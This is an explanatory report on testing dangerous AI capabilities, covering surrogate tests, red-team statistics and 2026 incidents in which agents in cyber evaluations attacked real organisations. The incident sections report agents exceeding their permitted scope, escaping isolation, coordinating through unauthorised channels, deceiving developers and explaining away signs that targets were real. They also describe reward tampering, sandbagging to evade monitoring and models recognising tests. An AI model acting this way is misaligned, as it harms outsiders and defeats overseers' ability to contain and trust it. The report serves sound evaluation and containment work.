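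The method depends on knowing how quickly things can get worse. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used family of these algorithms, which come with a guarantee of avoiding unsafe trials with high probability. The guarantee requires a limit on how complicated the unknown function can be, which engineers can rarely work out in practice. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation had used rules of thumb instead, which invalidated the guarantee. They proposed a version that needs only a limit on how steeply the function can change.

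Even that weaker assumption is doubtful for AI systems. New scaffolding made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting software flaws, so a change that looks small to an evaluator can greatly increase a system's capabilities. Starting on a disconnected network and adding access gradually is still sensible, but earlier safe runs don't guarantee that the next step is safe.

A hazard limit can also rule out a worthwhile test. In the worked example, a limit of 0.5 would exclude the direct test, which has a hazard of 1 and a net benefit of 7, so the evaluator would have to choose the surrogate, which has a net benefit of 4.5. An evaluator who thinks the direct test's true hazard might be 10 rather than 1 may be happy to accept the smaller net benefit.

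### Where the disagreement lies

People who prefer direct tests, surrogates or exclusion could agree on everything in the worked example except three points.

One factor is the surrogate's accuracy. With a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95, the surrogate would be worth about 7.2, and it would beat a direct test with a hazard of 1 if its own hazard stayed at 0.1. It would be useless if its sensitivity were 0.5.

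Another is the probability of an accident. If an accident would cause a loss of 100, a hazard of 1 means a 1% chance of an accident. If the chance were really 4%, the direct test's net benefit would fall to 4, and the original surrogate would be better. Few evaluators can tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance before running the test.

The last is whether a benefit to some people can justify a risk to others at all. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) takes an intermediate position based on the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics. It allows an experiment that risks human life only if the humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risk and can't be achieved by safer means. A direct test could meet both conditions if it would catch dangers that the surrogate misses. But someone who thinks evaluators may never expose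 outsiders to risk without their consent would reject the test whether its hazard was 1 or 0.01.

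## How much surrogate tests miss

The worked example assumed a surrogate that flags 90% of dangerous models. Evaluators can find the real figure only by comparing the surrogate's results with those of the direct tests they hoped to avoid. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades and have a theory of when one measurement can stand in for another.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

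A trial that counts patient deaths can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, as a surrogate endpoint.

The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those heartbeats. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose irregular heartbeats were suppressed, so every patient in the trial had a good result on the surrogate. They then gave 1,498 of these patients either a placebo or one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide. The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

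In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the real outcome, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and T the treatment, the last criterion is P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S), which means that once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing their treatment doesn't improve your prediction of their outcome. Irregular heartbeats predicted death but failed the last criterion, because encainide and flecainide also affected survival in a way that counting irregular heartbeats didn't detect.

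Surrogates have failed in other cases besides CAST. According to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), many drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved early on the basis of surrogates did not reach full approval after trials measured the real outcome. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) adds that a surrogate that works in one study may work less well for a different group of patients. Each new AI model is like a new group of patients, so evaluators should expect this problem often.

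### Predicting the effect of a change

Companies that sell AI products have a harmless version of the same problem when they want to release a change based on offline tests, without first trying it on real users. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, points out that the usual checks don't justify this. Even if a company knows that its automated judge agrees with human judges, or that its benchmark ranks models as people would, it still doesn't know whether a change that raises the test score will improve outcomes for users. To learn that, it needs a record of many similar changes, with the effects on both test scores and users measured for each one.

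Meeting Prentice's criteria is not enough either. Two changes to a support chatbot could each raise its test score by one point but have opposite effects on customers. With one change, every extra point means two more customers per hundred get their problem solved, and with the other it means two fewer. The score captures the whole effect of each change, but a manager who sees only that the score went up cannot tell whether customers are better off. Conversely, if a series of changes had always raised the score and the outcome by equal amounts, through unrelated causes, the score would be an excellent predictor even though it failed Prentice's criteria.

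This is mildly good news for red-teaming, because a surrogate doesn't have to reproduce the mechanism of the danger. But evaluators then have to show that the surrogate's results have tracked direct results across many models or tasks, and very few direct results exist for hazardous abilities.

In Schultzberg's running example, which uses invented figures, the test score explains 60% of the variation in the real effect (an R² of 0.6). Random measurement error lowers the apparent R² to 0.24, so evaluators can underrate a good surrogate if they compare it with noisy data.

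Even 0.6 is of limited use. Suppose the company will approve a change on the test alone only if there is at most a 5% risk that it does no good, and will reject one only if there is at most a 5% risk that it would have helped. With Schultzberg's figures, the company could approve about 7% of changes and reject about 3%, and would have to try the other 90% on users. Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 real changes from Upworthy, a website known for testing rival headlines on its readers. Test scores were only weakly related to readers' behaviour, although both had been measured precisely, and under the rule every change needed a trial on readers.

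*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a minimum out-of-sample R² of 0.25 for surrogates on dangerous tasks. A surrogate that just meets this minimum reduces the typical prediction error by only 13% compared with guessing the average every time. If the R² in Schultzberg's example were 0.25, the company could approve fewer than one change in 500 without a trial on users. An appendix to the proposal uses a weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25, which is equivalent to an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by 3%.

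The proposal measures the similarity of two tasks by rating each on 18 features, including the expertise it needs, the materials involved and whether the harm can be undone. In one example, a protocol for making a harmless protein scores 0.78 for similarity to a plan for acquiring dual-use biological materials, and a formula converts this into an 88% chance that the harmless task is a valid proxy. The ratings and the formula's parameters are illustrative. With those parameters, a proxy with nothing in common with the dangerous task would still have a 68% chance of being valid, so the formula needs to be fitted to real data before anyone uses it.

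To fit it, researchers would have to measure how much AI helps with the target tasks as well as the proxies, which they could do for targets that are only mildly hazardous. Extending the result to weapons would assume that similarity between proxy and target matters in the same way for very dangerous tasks, which is plausible but hard to check.

### What a clean result is worth

A surrogate that predicts well on average may still provide little evidence when it finds nothing wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a developer's mind. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a model produces harmful output in 1% or 0.5% of attempts. If 520 test prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set) produce no harmful output, that result is about 14 times more likely at 0.5% than at 1%, which is strong evidence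 for the lower rate. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times more likely at the lower rate.

Rarer harms require larger tests. To raise the odds of the lower rate over the higher one tenfold, a developer needs 458 prompts with no harmful result when the higher rate is 1%, about 46,000 when it is one in 10,000, and 460,000 when it is one in 100,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the practical limit. Real test sets contain far fewer independent prompts than their nominal size, because many of their prompts are variations on the same few templates.

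A large test can also measure the wrong thing. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and one other, to 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The questions came from ordinary use, so this doesn't prove that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

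The same calculation gives much more weight to tests by skilled red teams, whose attacks can separate dangerous models from safe ones. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign is nine times as likely when the model is safe. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand attempts. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely when the model is safe. To interpret a failed campaign, readers therefore need the red team's success rates against both dangerous and safe models.

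Evaluators can measure the 90% by running the same campaign on a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report this rate. Reporting it would be an easy improvement, although a positive control for a weapons test is itself a dangerous model that the developer has to keep.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and the harm rates are assumptions. Even if those rates were quite different, ordinary benchmarks still couldn't rule out rare catastrophes.

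### Two substitutes tested in a laboratory

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests how much a written test can miss. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models, then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet and 76 to work with only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked on their own for 39 four-hour sessions. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and they chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

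Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three central tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

Partial progress looked somewhat better for AI. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% of people kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can find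 patterns that aren't there, so this estimate deserves less trust than one planned in advance, but it uses far more of the data than a comparison based on nine successes.

How reassuring this is depends on how much help would be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests designing such studies to detect the smallest worrying effect, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. The trial did fairly well by that standard, since both intervals end at 2.62. But if a doubling would worry a government, the trial's results don't rule one out.

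Participants made a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The trial limited them to eight weeks and did not let them ask other people for help, but a determined attacker might practise for longer or get help. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

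The trial also used old models. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI models such as o3. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

Written tests would have given a more alarming picture. Leading models had outperformed experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, yet in the trial they often gave people incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A beginner may follow a wrong answer that an expert could spot and ask about again. In an earlier Anthropic study listed in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, people scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 when drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The estimate from the laboratory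 trial, where the same model was among those available, was much lower at 1.42. But the two studies used different people and tasks, and 2.5 falls within the interval around the laboratory estimate, so the gap is only suggestive.

In their 2025 experiments, Ikonomova and colleagues used harmless proteins as surrogates for dangerous ones, and computer predictions of a protein's shape as a surrogate for what it does. The experiments showed that predicted shape was an unreliable guide to function, so a study that relied on the predictions would have overstated the danger.

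But the experiments couldn't test whether results from harmless proteins predict results for dangerous ones, because that would have required redesigning and making the dangerous ones. A toxin might tolerate redesign better or worse than the proteins tested.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike cells, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Later that year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of transcripts from one automated audit, the model said it might be in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations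 of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may recognise tests at different rates.

A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting its mentions gives only a lower limit on how often it suspects one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, only where the model writes it down. Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could also underperform on purpose without being caught. That doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted, but an evaluator could no longer count on noticing if it did.

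Most obviously, a dangerous model that recognises the surrogate as a test can behave well during it. If dangerous models in the worked example recognised the surrogate half the time and passed whenever they did, its sensitivity would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. A model that passed would then have a 15% chance of being dangerous instead of 3%, so the developer would use strong safeguards whatever the result, and the surrogate would be worthless. Kaur points out that a positive control may not reveal the problem, because the control model may be worse at recognising tests than the model under evaluation.

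Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that decides a network is fake may attack it because it thinks nobody can be hurt, as a person might in a video game. If such false alarms reduced the surrogate's specificity from 0.8 to 0.6, its value would fall from 4.6 to 3. The model can also be wrong that the network is fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that models in its July incidents may have explained away signs that the internet was real.

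Evaluators can't simply adjust the score for this, because they rarely know which effect is larger. The larger effect may also differ between models, which makes comparing them risky. A newer model could score better than an older one because it behaves better or because it is better at spotting tests.

### Simulations that found danger

Despite these problems, some simulated tests have revealed behaviour that developers needed to know about. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an isolated environment without internet access, where the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at a security task. AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers. The software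 projects and the people running them were simulated.

GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

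AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, but the automated reply to Astra's requests may also have affected the rate. Help Net Security reports that Astra often requested permission before attacking. The reply told it to rely on its own judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor would probably have said no. However, Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval even when its reasoning had noted that the reply was probably automated, and the older models never requested permission.

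OpenAI's tests had ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in one test and Astra never did.

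Both sets of results could be accurate. AISI counted an attack only if the model completed it, so a less capable model that tried as often would score lower. Sol's 6.3% may be low partly because some of its attempts failed. The scenarios also differed, and Astra may have learned to respect boundaries in situations like those in OpenAI's tests without doing so elsewhere. OpenAI later revised its system card to clarify which tests it had built after training and to warn that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. A developer that had seen only its own surrogate results would have reached the wrong conclusion about AISI's scenario.

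OpenAI reported that in AISI's July test on the live internet, Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. Sol's behaviour in AISI's simulation was therefore not just a product of the simulation. But the comparison is rough, and two actions during a different task don't tell us whether 6.3% is too high or too low.

Anthropic suspected that training tasks a model could pass by cheating had contributed to the summer's incidents. To test this, it trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real training environments in which a model had cheated or could have cheated. It then put the model into scenarios based partly on AISI's incident and on the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Another language model simulated the result of every tool call, so the model under test could not touch a real system.

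The deliberately trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, give advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same cybersecurity scenarios.

Comparing the model's behaviour before and after the extra training gives more convincing evidence than a single score. If the simulation looked equally fake to the model both times, its fakeness cannot explain the difference. The training might have changed how the model treats apparent tests, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range of misbehaviour.

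The public models' better results are weaker evidence because Claude models had already acted without authorisation on the live internet that July, and the simulation may not have reproduced what led them to do so. An attack that succeeds with a simulated tool can also fail on a real server, so the experiment shows what the trained model would attempt more clearly than what it could do.

To test ability, evaluators need a more exact copy of the real target. AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company with strong security controls, and AISI did not plant a route into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

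This range, too, differed from a real network in ways that could bias the result in either direction. It had automated protection but no people responding to alarms, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. A faulty router setting also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. These differences made the attack easier. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

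### Comparing surrogates with direct results

Surrogate tests work best for finding out whether a model can or will do something at all, or whether one change made it more dangerous. A few successes can answer the first question. Running the same simulation before and after the change can answer the second, even if the simulation is rather unrealistic. Surrogates are much worse at estimating how often something would happen in real use, or at showing that it wouldn't happen. They are also poor at predicting the results of long projects in which a person has to do most of the work, as the laboratory trial showed for written tests.

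Better data would narrow the disagreement about accuracy. For cyber abilities, evaluators could find organisations willing to let a model attack an isolated copy of a real network while their own security staff defend it, and build a cheaper simulation of the same network. They would then randomly assign runs of the same model to the copy or the simulation, and compare how often it succeeds and how often it leaves the permitted scope. By the standard formula, about 29 pairs of tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 123 pairs would give the same chance for a correlation of 0.25. This would be a large project, but probably feasible for a government institute.

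Willingness to attack outsiders is harder to compare, because it depends partly on whether the model believes the outsiders are real. Unplanned incidents provide some direct results, and evaluators can recreate an incident in simulation to see whether the same model does the same thing. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for this kind of testing, but cautioned that evaluators also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

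In biology, researchers can compare written tests with harmless laboratory work, and both with slightly riskier work under supervision. Even these comparisons will be slow, since the trial by Hong and colleagues took 153 people eight weeks to produce one such data point.

One round of comparisons won't be enough, because a surrogate's accuracy can change as models do. Schultzberg shows that a company that releases changes on test scores alone stops measuring the outcomes, so it won't notice when the scores no longer predict them as they used to. The remedy is to test a random share of the approved changes directly. An AI evaluator could likewise run direct tests on a random tenth of the models that a surrogate clears. In the worked example, where only models with the dangerous capability can cause accidents, this would add a hazard of 0.002H per model, compared with 0.2H for testing every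 model directly. If H is 20, that is an expected loss of 0.04, which is a small loss to accept for finding out that a surrogate no longer works. If H is a pandemic, even a tenth may be too many, and evaluators would have to partly assume that the surrogate is accurate.

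## How often tests have caused harm, and what evaluators changed

The worked example used invented accident probabilities. Real figures became available in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outsiders during cyber tests. Anthropic had mistakenly believed its agents were offline. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated environment.

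### Isolation that was missing

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported on 30 July that in six of them a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, all involving test environments from Irregular, a firm that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

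Four of the runs belong to the name-collision case. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, which Anthropic considers the most serious effect of the three incidents. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, where the model stole credentials and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.

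The models got in with basic techniques and did not need to find complex flaws. A fairly unskilled model can cause an accident if it has an open connection and enough badly protected targets, whereas the worked example assumed that only a model with the dangerous capability could. Running direct tests only on models that a surrogate has cleared would therefore remove less of the hazard than the example suggested.

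Nobody noticed these break-ins when they happened. The earliest was in April, but Anthropic found all three on 24 July, the day after it began its review. It could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI are among the other developers that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that a case involving Meta's model Muse Spark exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

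### Internet access that AISI allowed

AISI allowed its agents to use the internet, for reasons it has since reconsidered, but not to use it against anyone. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Most came from one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public software project. That agent also sent people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful code. Separately, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

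AISI's investigation has found no real-world harm. A maintainer of the software project spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and a member of the public who had become suspicious opened the code in a secure, isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases people's caution only narrowly prevented harm, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

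### Isolation that the models defeated

OpenAI attributes its incident mainly to an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in infrastructure they shared, gained internet access and got into other organisations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says the agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

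METR investigated how the agents had worked together. They were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 then took part in the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. An evaluator testing one agent at a time could have missed this coordination.

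Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI, the tester, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI saw suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, halted its cyber evaluations and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

### Two rates that can't be compared

Anthropic's review found a break-in in 0.004% of runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of runs, nearly 2,000 times as often. Neither figure is a general accident rate, though someone could quote Anthropic's to defend hazardous testing or AISI's to argue for stopping it.

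The largest difference is probably in which runs each organization counted. AISI's 122 runs all had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations take place in environments with no connection. If only 73 of those runs had an open connection, the rate of break-ins among them would be 8.2%, the same as AISI's rate of unsanctioned actions. The number of connected runs may have been much higher, but nobody can say how dangerous an open connection was in Anthropic's tests without knowing that number.

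The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any action beyond the scope of the test, including messages and failed attempts. AISI's count would be much smaller by Anthropic's standard, and might be zero. Anthropic's count could be larger if it used AISI's standard, because it would also include runs in which a model reached the internet and tried something without gaining access.

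Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of AISI's ten affected runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other.

| Runs reviewed | Number of runs | Affected runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
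| Anthropic, all models | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 alone, while the other five models had no incidents in 44 runs. If AISI had tested only those five, it might have concluded that open internet access was fairly safe, although 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of almost 7%.

The tasks also differed. AISI used two difficult ranges, and a fault in some prompts made the challenge look impossible. Anthropic's figure covers many exercises of different kinds.

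Both counts also depend on how well evaluators could detect incidents. AISI could combine automated scanning with expert reading for all 122 runs. Nobody can read 141,006 transcripts closely, so Anthropic's count of six should be treated as a minimum.

The runs were also not independent. Four of Anthropic's six used the same fictional company, with the same unfortunate name, and some of AISI's agents reused what earlier agents had left online. OpenAI's incident is an extreme case, because the agents were in contact with one another and joined a single attack. Dividing the 700 attackers by the 1,200 agents gives 58%, but this is very weak evidence of what one agent would do alone.

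In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had open internet access and a hard, sometimes faulty task, and it went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11% to 35%, and ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of producing at least one unsanctioned action. That is enough to rule out repeating the test in the same form, but not to estimate the hazard, which also depends on how much damage an unsanctioned action does. The rate counts a run that produced a rejected piece of code the same as one that led to a stolen database.

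Future reports would be much more useful if evaluators gave the number of runs with a live connection, listed failed attempts separately from break-ins, and explained how they searched for both.

### A judgment that became outdated

AISI has admitted that it was too slow to revisit its judgment that open internet access was an acceptable risk. Its own work had provided warnings. In March it published a benchmark to measure whether agents can escape from their sandboxes, the isolated environments they run in. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes had identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the operators was. In the spring it found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded this trend. On 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI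 disclosed the Hugging Face attack the same day, and AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions four days later.

The warnings are clearer in hindsight. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an environment meant to contain them, and a team that had allowed internet access might reasonably have thought its own agents had no containment to break out of. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July but did not publish its findings until a week later.

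The people at risk were outside AISI, which had mostly prepared for agents to break out of the sandbox or attack its own systems. No agent tried either. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except cyber testing, where agents have the most practice at attacking computers. Anthropic's precautions had a similar gap. In spring 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, but it says this work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

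The earlier judgment may have been correct when AISI made it. A weaker agent is less likely to find a way to affect outsiders, and the information from the test was just as useful. But the lack of known incidents before July 2026 is not strong evidence that none occurred, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they ran. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

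Approval to give a model internet access during a test should expire. If capabilities double every few months, an approval from a year ago was for a considerably weaker agent, even if the test range and instructions haven't changed. Evaluators could approve internet access for one model on one task and require a new decision before substituting a newer model. This would take more staff time, but far less than investigating an incident.

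### False statements and impossible tasks

Anthropic told the models, incorrectly, that they had no internet access. This made the lack of isolation more dangerous, because the models could assume that any real system they found was part of the test.

Mythos 5's written reasoning shows that it explained away signs that the registry was real. Early in its run, it noted that if the registry was on the real internet, publishing the software would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided that the registry was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When real security scanners began installing the software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

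Anthropic now wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, whereas the statement becomes false just when a limit is most needed.

An impossible task also makes a test more hazardous, because an agent trained to keep trying will look for another route when the intended one fails, and on a connected machine some of those routes lead to other people's computers. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model began attacking outsiders after failing to reach its intended target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task's scope.

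Fixing both problems takes less work than building a better range, but it would not have prevented every incident. AISI's agents sometimes went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had also not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In AISI's September simulations, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope targets even though AISI had spelled out the scope.

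### How much blame belongs to the models

In July, Anthropic published its findings and argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. The evaluators had misled the models about their surroundings and left the connection open. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real.

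This is a reasonable explanation of how the attacks began, but a weaker one of why they continued. In all four name-collision runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. An actor who fires a real gun after being told it is a prop has made an understandable mistake, but he shares the blame if he noticed that the bullets looked real and decided that a good film set would have realistic ones.

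By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its emphasis. It still described a failure of operational security, but added two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep a convenient belief, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

In a study for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation. They recreated the July evaluation in simulation and gave the model a summary of its actions so far. They then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation. The Indian Express reported that this did not reduce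 the rate of attacks, and that the model wrongly argued that real people were simulated but never that simulated people were real.

One objection is that the people in the recreated test really were simulated, so a model that correctly sensed this would have no reason to change its behaviour when the summary contradicted it. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the model's justifications were invalid whether or not its conclusion was true. More convincing evidence is that the model agreed, when asked, that people would be hurt. If it had worked out that nobody was real, it should have said so then. It may still have treated the question as a test of its values and the task as a game, but that should not reassure a developer much.

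Comparing models in the same situation is another way to separate the two explanations. Anthropic replayed the July run from a point partway through the transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The environment was the same, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Anthropic chose the starting point from a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% doesn't measure how likely Mythos 5 would be to attack in a new run. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models.

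The operational account is strongest for Anthropic's incidents, where the evaluators misled the models. It is weaker for AISI's, where the agents knew they had internet access and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. It is weakest for OpenAI's, where the agents broke through the isolation. Even there, the operators had given supposedly separate agents shared infrastructure with exploitable flaws.

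Evaluators can fix a test environment without first settling how much of the problem was the model's conduct. AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. However, a developer deciding whether to release Mythos 5 does need to know how much the model's conduct contributed, because a user's computer won't have AISI's network controls.

### New containment rules

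Anthropic concluded that it had relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and added more layers before resuming. Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to the same practices.

By default, the test environment may connect only to the model. The evaluator should first have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This trial is itself hazardous, so Anthropic wants it done offline and ideally inside a second isolated environment. A failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible, but it is much better to find a hole during a supervised trial than late in an unattended series of runs.

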